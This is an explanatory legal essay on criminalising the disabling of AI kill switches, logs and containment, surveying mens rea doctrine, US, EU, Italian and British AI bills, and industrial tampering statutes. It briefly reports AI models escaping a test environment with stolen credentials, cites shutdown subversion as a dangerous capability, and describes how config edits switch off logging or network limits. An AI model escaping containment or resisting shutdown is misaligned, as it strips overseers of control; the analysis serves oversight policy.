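# Criminal liability for AI developers who disable kill switches, logging or containment

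## What the offence would punish, and the legal terms it needs

A criminal offence of disabling AI safeguards would punish people who switch off, remove or bypass the controls that let humans stop, record or confine a powerful AI system. A wider version would also cover deploying such a system without legally required permission.

Suppose an engineer at a large AI developer is about to launch a model that is too slow, partly because software records each request it makes, each command it runs and each file it opens. The night before the launch, she turns the recording off. The launch goes ahead, nobody reports any harm, and a colleague turns the recording back on three weeks later. Has the engineer broken a law?

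In the United States, an AI company employee who disables logging quite possibly commits no crime. According to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), Congressman Ted Lieu maintains that AI companies have no legal duty even to keep a mechanism for shutting their systems down, though he was arguing for his own bill and talking about shutdown rather than logs. That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would not make the employee criminally liable either. It would require a company to preserve its operational data only after a government emergency order, and its penalties are civil and fall on companies. The answer may differ in the European Union and in some US states, whose AI laws impose duties of their own. The employer could discipline the employee, but a prosecutor could bring charges only for an offence defined in law.

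### What the safeguards do

For such an offence, a safeguard is any shutdown capability, logging system or containment measure that the law requires a developer to keep working.

A kill switch, or shutdown capability, is in practice a set of controls of different strengths. Anadolu Agency, explaining the House bill in July 2026, listed the ability to stop a model from processing new requests, cut off users, block suspicious accounts, reduce the model's computing power, disable single capabilities, or shut the whole thing down. The term's looseness causes trouble. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it unclear who triggers a kill switch and what it shuts off. A large model usually runs as many copies across many machines, so stopping it means reaching all of them. A developer without a working shutdown capability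 can still do this by hand, revoking passwords and ending processes one machine after another, but that takes time and the system keeps running in the meantime.

A log is an automatic record of what the system and its operators do. For an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by running code and using other software), a good log holds the instructions the agent received, the commands it ran, the websites it contacted, and the name of any employee who changed a setting. Monitoring software can scan the log as it grows and raise an alarm. Investigators can use it afterwards to reconstruct what happened, which is the use Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* gives for preserved operational data. Without a log, a developer who hears that someone has broken into a customer's network may be unable to tell whether its own model did it. In the opening example, nobody reported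 harm during the three weeks, but "nothing went wrong" is still a guess because the engineer removed the record that could have confirmed it.

Containment confines a system to permitted computers, networks and tools. Engineers typically build it from a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), a list of the addresses the system may contact, and passwords that give access only to what the task needs. If containment is disabled, a mistake or misuse can spread to other people's computers. Containment can also fail without anyone disabling it. In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of a test environment and into the developer platform Hugging Face. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to OpenAI. An offence aimed at people who disable safeguards would not clearly have applied to that incident.

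Developers can usually disable a kill switch, logging or containment without physical sabotage. Large developers run their systems from configuration files, which are lists of settings that thousands of machines read. An engineer can turn off logging by changing the share of events to record from 100 percent to zero. She can lift network restrictions by replacing the list of permitted addresses with a symbol that means "anywhere". Deployment software then copies the change to every machine, often within minutes, and the product keeps working, perhaps slightly faster.

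Engineers have good reasons to disable logs or loosen network rules, so it would be hard to take this power away from them. Logs take up storage, slow responses down and hold customers' private data, and a network rule that is too tight blocks legitimate work. Many companies require a second engineer to approve each change, but the reviewer may see only a one-line edit labelled "performance fix", and companies commonly let engineers skip the review in emergencies. The offence is hard to draft largely because the conduct that a legislature might want to punish looks, from outside, almost exactly like ordinary maintenance.

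### The parts of an offence

The elements of a crime are the facts that a prosecutor must prove. Hawaii's *HRS §702-205* is typical in listing them as conduct, the circumstances that accompany it, and its results. The prosecutor must usually also prove a mental element, or mens rea, which is the accused's state of mind.

In the logging case, the conduct is changing the setting. The circumstances are whatever else must be true at that moment, for instance that the model was powerful enough for the law to cover it, that the law required this particular log, and that no regulator had approved the change. A result would be something the change caused, such as a death, a financial loss, or a new danger.

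Some crimes, such as drunk driving, don't require a harmful result as murder does. An endangerment offence is complete once someone has created a danger, whether or not anyone gets hurt. The engineer's liability depends on whether the statute requires harm. If it does, she has committed no crime, and colleagues who do the same thing commit none either unless harm results.

Each extra element also makes the offence harder to prove. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft of Report No. 2*, part of a project to rewrite the criminal law of Washington, D.C., states the usual rule that the prosecution must prove every element beyond a reasonable doubt. Adding the words "and thereby created a risk of catastrophe" may spare some harmless people, but it also requires the prosecutor to prove another fact about a system that was keeping no records at the time.

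The colleague who notices on Monday that the log is off and leaves it off has only failed to act. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute (a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars) adopted in 1962, allows punishment for a failure to act in two situations: when the definition of the offence expressly makes the omission sufficient, or when some other law imposes a duty to do the thing omitted. In a country with no duty to keep a log, a statute that forbids "switching off" a log would therefore cover the engineer who switched it off but not the colleague who left it off.

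### The ladder of mental states

Mens rea can mean moral blameworthiness or, more strictly, the particular state of mind that the definition of an offence specifies. The strict sense is now more common, according to the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Adoption of a Comprehensive General Part in the Revised Criminal Code*, and it is the one drafters use. These states of mind can be ranked from most to least blameworthy, and each can be illustrated with an example from driving.

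Intent is the most culpable mental state. The Model Penal Code uses the word "purposely" to mean the same thing. A person intends a result when he consciously desires it. In the Supreme Court case *Borden v. United States* (2021), Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a man who drives straight at a neighbour he hates, wanting to hit him.

The next mental state is knowledge. A person acts knowingly when he knows his conduct is all but sure to bring about the result, "whatever his affirmative desire", according to the opinion quoted in the American Law Institute's *US Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* (2021). Kagan gives the example of a getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in his path and keeps driving, though he would have preferred an empty road.

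Recklessness means being aware of a serious and unjustified risk and taking it anyway. Under the Model Penal Code, taking the risk must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. In his dissent in *Borden*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh gives the example of a driver who goes 80 miles per hour through a neighbourhood and runs over a child. The driver didn't want to hit the child or know that he would, but he knew his driving might hurt somebody.

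Negligence doesn't require awareness of the risk. Suppose a driver reverses out of a driveway beside a school without looking, and it doesn't occur to her that a child might be behind the car, though it should have. Under the Code, this failure must also be gross, which separates criminal negligence from the ordinary carelessness that can lose someone a lawsuit.

Strict liability is the lowest level, and it requires no proof of a guilty state of mind. In most places, a driver who speeds because the speedometer reads ten miles per hour too low is still guilty.

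The difference between one mental state and the next, such as recklessness and knowledge, can add years to a prison sentence. In *Borden*, the U.S. Supreme Court decided that a conviction for reckless assault could not count towards a 15-year minimum sentence for repeat violent offenders. The more culpable mental states are also harder to prove. Justice Kagan made this point about purpose in a later case on criminal threats, in a passage that Ballotpedia's *Counterman v. Colorado* quotes. The Court chose recklessness as the standard in that case, partly because requiring purpose or knowledge would make it harder for states to act against real threats.

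If a statute doesn't specify a mental state, recklessness is enough under the Model Penal Code. Intent or knowledge also suffices, because proof of a more culpable mental state satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one. An introduction to Australia's *Commonwealth Criminal Code* describes a similar commitment to recklessness as the threshold of criminal liability. For crimes defined in other statutes, as an AI offence would be, the Model Penal Code accepts strict liability only where the legislature's purpose to impose it "plainly appears".

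An engineer's mental state can differ for each element of the offence. If she deliberately turned off a log, she may have known that the law required it, suspected as much, or never heard of the law. She may have weighed the danger that the model would do something harmful while unrecorded and gone ahead, or she may not have considered it. If the statute specifies only one mental state, as in "knowingly disables a required safeguard", the Model Penal Code applies it to every material element unless a contrary purpose plainly appears.

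That sounds generous to defendants, but two other rules in the Code pull against it:

- Ignorance of the law is normally no defence. An engineer who has never read the AI statute gains nothing from that, unless the offence itself makes knowledge of the law an element. A mistake about the facts is different. If she honestly believed that she was editing a test copy and not the live system, she did not knowingly disable the live log.
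- A person who is aware of a high probability that something is true counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes that it is not true. This matters for managers. One who tells his team to make the model faster by Friday and adds that he would rather not hear how may know more, in law, than he has arranged to be told.

### Crime or civil penalty

Instead of creating a crime, a legislature could subject developers to a civil penalty, which is a fine that a court or an agency imposes without a criminal conviction, usually on a lower standard of proof. Most civil cases in the United States require only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the claim is more likely true than not. If the people deciding the case think it 60 percent likely that a company switched off a required log, the company owes the penalty, but a jury in a criminal trial should acquit it on the same evidence.

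A public prosecutor also has to bring a criminal charge, while an agency can often pursue a civil penalty itself. In the United States, a defendant facing a serious criminal charge can insist on a jury. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, for example, the Secretary of Homeland Security could find a violation after notice and a hearing, then set a civil penalty of up to $2 million for each day the violation lasted. The company's degree of culpability would be one factor in setting the amount. In a criminal case, state of mind determines whether there is a crime at all, unless the offence is one of strict liability.

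The most obvious difference between criminal and civil liability is that people convicted of a crime can go to prison. Prosecutors in the United States can also charge companies, but a company can't be imprisoned. Under a civil scheme that fines only companies, the engineer and the manager who pushed for a quick launch pay nothing. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would allow up to 20 years in prison for certain people who recklessly violate it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, published while the bill was still in committee.

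Stigma is harder to measure, though it is arguably what most separates a conviction from a large financial penalty. A conviction is a public judgement that someone did wrong, and it can count against them in job applications, professional licensing and visa interviews. A company with enough revenue may come to treat a daily penalty as a cost of doing business, but an engineer is unlikely to see a criminal record that way. That is a reason to expect the threat of conviction to deter her, and also a reason to be careful about whom the offence covers.

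A drafter therefore has to make six decisions, roughly in this order. The first is whether civil penalties leave a gap that only a crime can fill. If they do, the drafter must decide which acts to forbid and on which safeguards, what state of mind the prosecutor must prove, whom the prosecutor may charge, from the engineer up to the company, and which kinds of testing, repair and emergency work to exempt. The last is how anyone would detect and prove a violation, since switching off a log may also prevent the evidence from being recorded.

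## What AI laws and bills require, and how they punish a breach

A ban on disabling required safeguards has no effect unless another rule requires them. Few AI laws do, and those in force mostly punish companies with fines. Several bills before the US Congress would require kill switches or logs. A few would create crimes, but for other conduct, such as building a forbidden system or letting an AI agent hack someone.

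### Laws already in force

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to have the means for a "full shutdown" in place before training began. An early version also required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, the crime of lying in a sworn statement. That clause would have punished lying about a safeguard rather than disabling it. It would have covered an executive who certified compliance knowing that an engineer had removed the shutdown capability, but not the engineer. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replaced the criminal penalty with civil ones in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

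California's next attempt, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and does not require a kill switch. Its strictest rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer that breaks its framework owes a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can sue to collect.

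Whether the engineer who turned off the log has put her employer in breach of SB 53 therefore depends largely on what the employer wrote in its framework. If the employer promised a record of every command the model runs, she has broken that promise. If it promised "appropriate monitoring", the attorney general will find a breach much harder to prove. The employer can also rewrite the framework to drop the log, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

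New York's RAISE Act follows the same model from 1 January 2027, with civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states impose the penalties on the developer rather than on individual engineers.

The European Union's AI Act is more specific about the controls. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, and Article 19 makes its provider keep the logs for at least six months. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. A provider that breaches these duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Intent and negligence affect the size of the fine, but the authorities don't need to prove either to establish a breach.

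Whether a system is "high-risk" depends mostly on its use, such as sorting job applicants or running part of an electricity grid. A general-purpose model doesn't become high-risk just by being powerful. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, but none of those provisions mentions a log or a stop button. The high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed them until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

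Italy has gone furthest towards criminal liability. Its Law 132 of 2025 instructs the government to create offences for failing to adopt or update safety measures when producing, releasing or professionally using AI. The failure must cause a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to the security of the state, and the offences must cover both intentional and negligent failures. Because they would punish omissions, they could apply to someone who notices that logging is off and leaves it off, if a prosecutor can show that this caused such a danger.

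Italy's law only instructs the government to create an offence by decree, and prosecutors can't charge anyone with it until the government issues that decree. The law gave the government twelve months from October 2025 to do so. Italy's value as a precedent depends on whether the decree has been published and on its final wording, since the government can narrow the offence considerably when drafting it.

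### The federal kill-switch bill

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require a kill switch, a duty that California's SB 53 leaves out. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by Congressman Lieu's office, the sponsors cite two events from that summer, the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face and a dispute over two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. The Department of Commerce had no power designed for shutting down the Anthropic models, so it "had to awkwardly use an export law" to do it.

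The bill covers a system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices, the company offers it to third parties, and the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions every year. As written, they exclude a model that a company uses only internally, however dangerous, and probably a model that has not yet launched, because it has earned nothing.

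Under the bill, a covered company would have to be able to stop the model's output, cut off users, suspend risky accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary would only have to consider requiring milder controls that people also call kill switches, such as slowing the model or disabling single capabilities. The Secretary would impose the duties by rule within 90 days of enactment, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. The bill has no matching duty to keep everyday logs or to contain the system.

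The Secretary could also issue an emergency order after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include loss of control over the system, and unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. The company could be penalized up to $20 million a day for disobeying, ten times the maximum for other violations.

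The bill's list of covered incidents also includes sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a covered system. This is the closest the bill comes to the conduct that a criminal offence would target, and the wording seems broad enough to include sabotage by an employee. Such an incident must be reported to the Secretary within 15 days and may lead to an emergency order, but the bill contains no penalty for the saboteur.

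The cure clause is the most awkward provision for a drafter. If an engineer removes the control that cuts off users because it keeps misfiring, and somebody restores it three weeks later, the company's exposure at $2 million a day is $42 million. But under the bill, a trivial violation, or a technical defect that results in a violation, "is not considered a violation" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Deliberately removing a control doesn't sound like a technical defect, but a company might describe it as the unforeseen side effect of a performance fix. Because the 30 days run from discovery, the company could still qualify even if a kill switch had not worked for a year.

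If Congress later made it a crime to cause a violation of this Act, the cure clause could erase the crime along with the violation. An engineer's guilt would then depend on how quickly her employer fixed what she did. To avoid this, a criminal provision would need to define the forbidden act independently of the violation, or exclude deliberate disabling from the cure clause.

### Audits and emergency orders

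Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would apply something like California's approach nationally. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to write, publish and obey a framework. Breaking it would cost up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. Three weeks without a promised log could cost $21 million, whereas SB 53 might treat them as a single violation.

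The bill would also require an independent auditor to examine each year whether the developer had followed its framework. The auditor would have access to records, systems and staff, and would report any material deviation. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation as well, which would report to the government at least every six months. The engineer's log would be back on long before most of these reviews, but an auditor who asked for records from the three weeks it was off would find them missing.

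These penalties mostly don't depend on anyone's state of mind. The bill makes an exception for the report that a developer publishes with each new model. It forbids *knowingly* inaccurate or misleading statements in that report, and exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Its emergency orders could apply more directly to disabling a safeguard. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even one the developer uses only internally. The order could make the restriction depend on whether specified safeguards are present. For example, if an order let a developer run a model only while its logging and network restrictions were working, switching off the logging would breach the order.

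Such an order would bind the developer and anyone else who has actual notice of it and acts together with the developer in the restricted activity, which could include an engineer. That makes it one of the few provisions in this area under which an individual employee could owe a duty concerning a particular safeguard. But that duty would arise only after the Secretary had found an imminent catastrophe, and most cases of disabled logging will never come close to that threshold.

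### Bills that require logs

Logs get less attention in Congress than kill switches. The *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a discussion draft from Senator Warner's office, would require consumer AI agents to keep real-time records of what they do on a user's behalf. The provider would have to give the user those records unless the user had already told the agent to delete them. According to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*, a breach would count as an unfair or deceptive act, which falls under consumer-protection law.

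These records protect the customer, much as a bank statement does. An investigator looking into whether an agent broke into a hospital network would want records that the user can't delete. In Warner's design a missing log might be lawful, so lawmakers could not simply attach a criminal offence to this duty.

The Stop Rogue AI Act seems closer to what an investigator needs. Enterprise DNA (2026), a commercial training company that advises businesses on AI, says the bill requires tamper-proof logs of agents' actions, to standards that CISA would help develop. Because this account is secondhand, a drafter should rely on the bill's own text for the duty and its penalties.

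### Deploying without permission

Few laws require permission to deploy an AI system, so a crime of unauthorised deployment would have little to enforce. The FRONTIER Act would forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, with a penalty of $10,000 for each day of non-compliance. This is more like registration than approval, because the statement identifies the developer, its owners and its contacts, and the government doesn't assess the model before accepting it.

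An earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, went further. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would ban any deployment of a covered model, including open-source release, unless the developer was complying with a federal testing programme at the Department of Energy. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. Such a high minimum is unusual, since most of these bills set a maximum and let the agency or court impose less.

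The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026 would require companies to get federal authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying advanced models, and approval for each model before deployment. Tom's Guide reports that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence could also order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. The penalties include prison terms, and a company that broke the law could also lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets.

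*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, describes penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bill's pauses and prohibitions. It compares the 20-year maximum sentence with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The summary doesn't mention a mental element. The recklessness standard comes from Tom's Guide, which describes the people at risk as "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals". If that description is accurate, the offence might cover a manager who ordered the launch of an unapproved model but not the ordinary engineer who carried out the order.

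The bill mentions shutdown mainly as something a dangerous model might resist. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Sanders's office, gives subverting shutdown commands as an example of the abilities that would make a system illegal. The prohibition covers what a model can do, so a person who disables the kill switch of an approved model that does not resist shutdown would probably break the law only if the new department had made a working kill switch a condition of approval.

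### Other criminal proposals

In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make operators and developers of AI agents "criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents", as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, put it. It would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. According to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, the bill would apply to:

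- operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss;
- developers who knew, or had reason to know, that their agent could hack into computers and did not put reasonable safeguards in place.

Among current federal proposals, the rule for developers comes closest to a crime about safeguards. If a team removes the network restrictions around an agent that it knows can break into computers, and the agent attacks a hospital, the team has arguably failed to implement reasonable safeguards. The bill might also cover cases like the Hugging Face break-in, where containment failed without anyone disabling it, because a developer can also fail to implement reasonable safeguards by never building adequate ones.

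It covers only hacking, so it would not apply to removing a kill switch from a model that cannot hack. Liability also seems to depend on a hacking offence, or at least an attempt or conspiracy to commit one, which would exclude an engineer whose log was off for three weeks without incident. "Had reason to know" is a low threshold for a crime, since a developer could be guilty without realising what its agent could do.

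The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), or GUARD Act, would create federal crimes for making a chatbot publicly available while knowing or recklessly disregarding that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to kill themselves or commit violence. Each offence would carry a fine of up to $250,000, with no prison term.

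The Senate Judiciary Committee narrowed that bill's offences but raised the fine, which had been $100,000. The original text covered people who "design, develop, or make available" a chatbot, while the amended version covers only those who make one publicly available. The original sexual offence also applied if a chatbot *posed a risk* of soliciting minors, but under the amended version the chatbot must actually do what the bill forbids. A safeguard offence would have to cover risk, because its purpose is to punish people before the model has harmed anyone.

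A Tennessee bill, SB 1493, shows how far a legislature might go in criminalising AI development itself. As introduced, it would make it a Class A felony, the same class as second-degree murder in that state, to knowingly train an AI to do certain things, including encouraging suicide and providing emotional support through open-ended conversation. Many ordinary chatbots do the latter. The bill does not address kill switches or logs, but it suggests why developers worry about criminal laws that define conduct loosely. A severe sentence for training an AI to provide "emotional support" could threaten people whom few voters would want to see in prison.

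### Britain's proposals

British law imposes fewer AI-specific duties whose breach could be made an offence. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* criticises regulators' lack of power to test AI systems before release or block releases they consider too dangerous. Developers cooperate with the government's AI Security Institute voluntarily, and the institute has no statutory power. A British engineer who disabled a safeguard might breach her contract or some general law, but she wouldn't be breaching an enforceable order from an AI regulator to keep the safeguard in place.

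A second parliamentary committee, which covers business and science, wants to change that. Its report, *Guardrails for Growth*, calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill, according to a summary by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. The committee lists ten weaknesses, including poor controls on training, testing, internal deployment and containment. It wants a new regulator that could pause risky training, prohibit deployment and suspend services.

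The committee also wants criminal offences to deter "harmful misuse and activities that enable it". This most naturally refers to people who use AI to do harm and people who help them, though a lawyer could stretch "activities that enable it" to cover someone who removes a model's containment and so lets a criminal use it. An engineer who turns off a log to speed up a launch hasn't misused the model, and may not have enabled anyone else to misuse it.

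UK ministers have talked about human control of AI without proposing a specific offence. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs in November 2026 that humans must control AI and be able to step in if it goes wrong, as WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports. He wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI a year later. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* adds that developers would have to report incidents and let independent experts assess how they manage risks. These are policy aims for now, but could become legal duties. A private member's bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, is also before Parliament, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. Such bills rarely become law without government support.

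### The gap

The table lists the main provisions. Where the mental element is "none", the government can establish a breach without proving anyone's state of mind, although state of mind may still affect the size of the penalty.

| Law or bill | Duty or prohibition | Main sanction | Mental element | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Keep a full-shutdown capability | Civil penalties, after the perjury clause was dropped | None for the shutdown duty | Vetoed September 2024 |
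| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework | Up to $1 million per violation | None for breaking the framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | None for most duties | Takes effect January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Logs and a stop function | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | None | Duties apply from December 2027 and August 2028 |
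| Italy, Law 132/2025 | Adopt and update AI safety measures | Criminal offences, to be set by decree | Intent or negligence | Law in force; the offences depend on the decree |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep a shutdown capability; obey emergency orders | Up to $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an order | None | Introduced July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Follow a framework; accept audits; register | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10,000 a day if unregistered | None for most duties; knowledge for false statements | House bill, July 2026 |
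| AI AGENT Act | Keep records for users of consumer agents | Consumer-protection enforcement | None stated | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Join federal testing before deployment | At least $1 million a day | None stated | Introduced 2025 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Do not build superintelligence or deploy advanced models without approval | Up to 20 years in prison; loss of authorisation | Recklessness, as reported | In committee when reported, autumn 2026 |
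| AI Agent Accountability Act | Take reasonable safeguards against hacking by agents | Criminal and civil liability | Developers: knew or had reason to know | Announced October 2026 |
| GUARD Act | Do not offer chatbots that sexually exploit minors or incite them to violence | Fine of up to $250,000 per offence | Knowledge or recklessness | Out of Senate committee, May 2026 |
| Tennessee SB 1493 | Do not train AI for listed purposes | Class A felony | Knowledge | Introduced for the 2026 session |

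None of these American or EU provisions makes disabling a working safeguard a crime in itself, and Italy's planned offences would apply only if there were also a concrete danger. If an engineer knowingly turns off a required log, with no harm and no emergency order in force, her employer may face a fine, but she risks at most dismissal unless a criminal law written for another purpose covers what she did.

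## Existing crimes of disabling alarms, brakes and monitors

A British factory worker who jams the guard on a cutting machine can go to prison for up to two years, even if nobody gets hurt. Other countries have similar crimes for mines, building sites and power stations. Safety devices need this protection because they interrupt profitable work, and people under pressure to keep going find ways around them. An engineer who turns off logging because it slows the system down has much the same motive.

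Drafters can borrow wording from these statutes. In the best-known cases, however, prosecutors either dropped the tampering charge or never brought one, and won their convictions on other charges, such as fraud or conspiracy.

### Six statutes

The closest American model is in the Clean Air Act. Factories and power stations must measure what leaves their chimneys, and regulators rely on those readings much as they would rely on an AI developer's logs. The Act punishes anyone who knowingly "falsifies, tampers with, renders inaccurate, or fails to install" a monitoring device or method that it requires (42 U.S.C. 7413(c)(2)(C)). The Environmental Protection Agency, which enforces the Act, lists the elements of this crime in *Criminal Provisions Clean Air Act*, and they include neither pollution nor danger. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, doubled for a repeat offender. Under a separate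 offence, someone who releases a hazardous pollutant, knowing that this puts another person in imminent danger of death or serious injury, faces up to 15 years.

Section 8 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 is broader. It forbids anyone to "intentionally or recklessly interfere with or misuse" anything that health and safety law requires someone to provide for people's health, safety or welfare. Because the section covers "anything", a prosecutor would not have to argue about whether software is a device. The ban applies to everybody, including visitors and contractors. A prosecutor might try to use section 8 against an AI company, but would have to show that health and safety law required the log, which the company would surely dispute.

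Article 437 of the Italian Penal Code makes it a crime to remove or damage equipment or signs meant to prevent disasters or accidents at work, or to fail to install them. The person must act intentionally but need not want anyone to get hurt. The sentence is six months to five years if no disaster or accident follows, and three to ten years if one does. Article 451, a lesser offence, covers negligence, but only for equipment used in firefighting and rescue.

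Section 145(2) of the German Criminal Code makes it a crime to intentionally or knowingly remove, alter or disable a protective device meant to prevent accidents or public danger. It also protects warning signs and rescue equipment. The maximum sentence is two years, and the section does not apply where the act is punishable as ordinary property damage. Disabling a log would fit the section poorly, because a log records accidents but does not prevent them, unless monitoring software reads it and raises an alarm.

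China's article 134-1, in force since March 2021, is the most useful of the six for an AI drafter, since its three branches cover nearly everything that an AI offence might. It applies to people in production or business operations who break safety rules and do one of the following:

- switch off or destroy monitoring, alarm, protective or rescue equipment, or falsify, hide or destroy its data;
- refuse to obey an official order to stop work, stop using equipment or fix a major hazard;
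- carry on a highly dangerous activity, such as mining or metal smelting, without the required safety approval.

In AI terms, the acts covered by Article 134-1 would be disabling a safeguard, defying an emergency order and unauthorised deployment. The prosecutor must also show a real danger of a fatal accident or other serious consequences, and the maximum sentence is only one year. If the accident happens, more serious offences apply. The article does not name a mental element, and Chinese scholars disagree about whether it requires intent.

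The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, also British, is the only one of the six written with software in mind. It makes a company answerable for how a self-driving car behaves, and punishes the company for withholding safety information from the authorities or giving them false or misleading safety information. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead, but the company has a defence if it shows that it took reasonable precautions. If the offence is linked to a death or serious injury, the maximum sentence rises from two years to 14. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in 2027, so no court has tested these offences. Like the perjury clause that California dropped from SB 1047, they would cover an executive who falsely told the regulator that logging was on, but not the engineer who turned it off.

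| Law | Forbidden acts | Mental element | Must the prosecutor prove danger? | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Clean Air Act, 42 U.S.C. 7413(c)(2)(C) | Falsify, tamper with, render inaccurate, fail to install | Knowledge | No | 2 years; 4 for a repeat offence |
| Britain, Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, s. 8 | Interfere with, misuse | Intent or recklessness | No | 2 years |
| Italy, Penal Code art. 437 | Fail to install, remove, damage | Intent | No | 5 years; 10 if a disaster or accident follows |
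| Germany, Criminal Code s. 145(2) | Remove, alter, make unusable | Intent or knowledge | No | 2 years |
| China, Criminal Law art. 134-1 | Switch off or destroy equipment; falsify, hide or destroy data; defy an order; operate without approval | Not stated | Yes | 1 year |
| Britain, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Give false safety information, withhold it | None, with a defence of reasonable precautions | No | 2 years; 14 if linked to death or serious injury |

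Legislatures have mostly set a maximum of about two years for disabling a device without causing harm, far below the 20 years in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. A drafter who wants a longer sentence has a precedent in Italy's two-step approach, where prosecutors have to prove harm only when they seek the higher sentencing range.

### The methane monitor at Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey Energy, the mine's owner, had a long record of safety violations there.

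US mining rules require a methane monitor on the machines that cut coal. The monitor must warn the crew when methane reaches 1 percent of the air and shut off the machine's power at 2 percent, which makes it both an alarm and a kill switch. It must also shut off the power when it is faulty, so a broken monitor stops production until somebody repairs it.

Gary May, the mine's superintendent, admitted that about two months before the explosion he had ordered someone to rewire the monitor on one machine so that the machine could keep running. He also admitted tipping off miners underground when inspectors arrived and leaving hazards out of a record book. The explosion began at a different machine, so the rewired monitor didn't cause the deaths.

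May pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the United States by obstructing federal mine inspectors, and in January 2013 a judge sentenced him to 21 months in prison and a $20,000 fine. Prosecutors did not charge him with tampering. They had good reason to choose conspiracy, which carried up to five years in prison, whereas a first wilful breach of a mine safety standard, such as the rule on monitors, carried no more than one. The same mining statute allows up to five years for a false statement in a required record, so a superintendent risked a longer sentence for writing that a monitor worked than for having it rewired.

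Don Blankenship, Massey's chief executive, went to trial in 2015. Prosecutors argued that he had pushed for production while knowing that the mine broke safety rules day after day. They did not accuse him of ordering anyone to disable the monitor or of causing the explosion. The jury convicted him of conspiring to wilfully violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanour, and acquitted him of the felony charges, which concerned statements to investors and regulators. He received the maximum sentence of one year in prison and a $250,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017.

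In May's case, the rewired monitor was vivid evidence for a charge about deceiving inspectors. A similar charge would be harder to bring against the engineer with the log. Most of the AI laws described above don't entitle any inspector to look at it, and without that entitlement she has obstructed nobody. A tampering offence matters more in a field with few inspections, because the prosecutor has fewer other charges to bring.

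### Volkswagen's defeat devices

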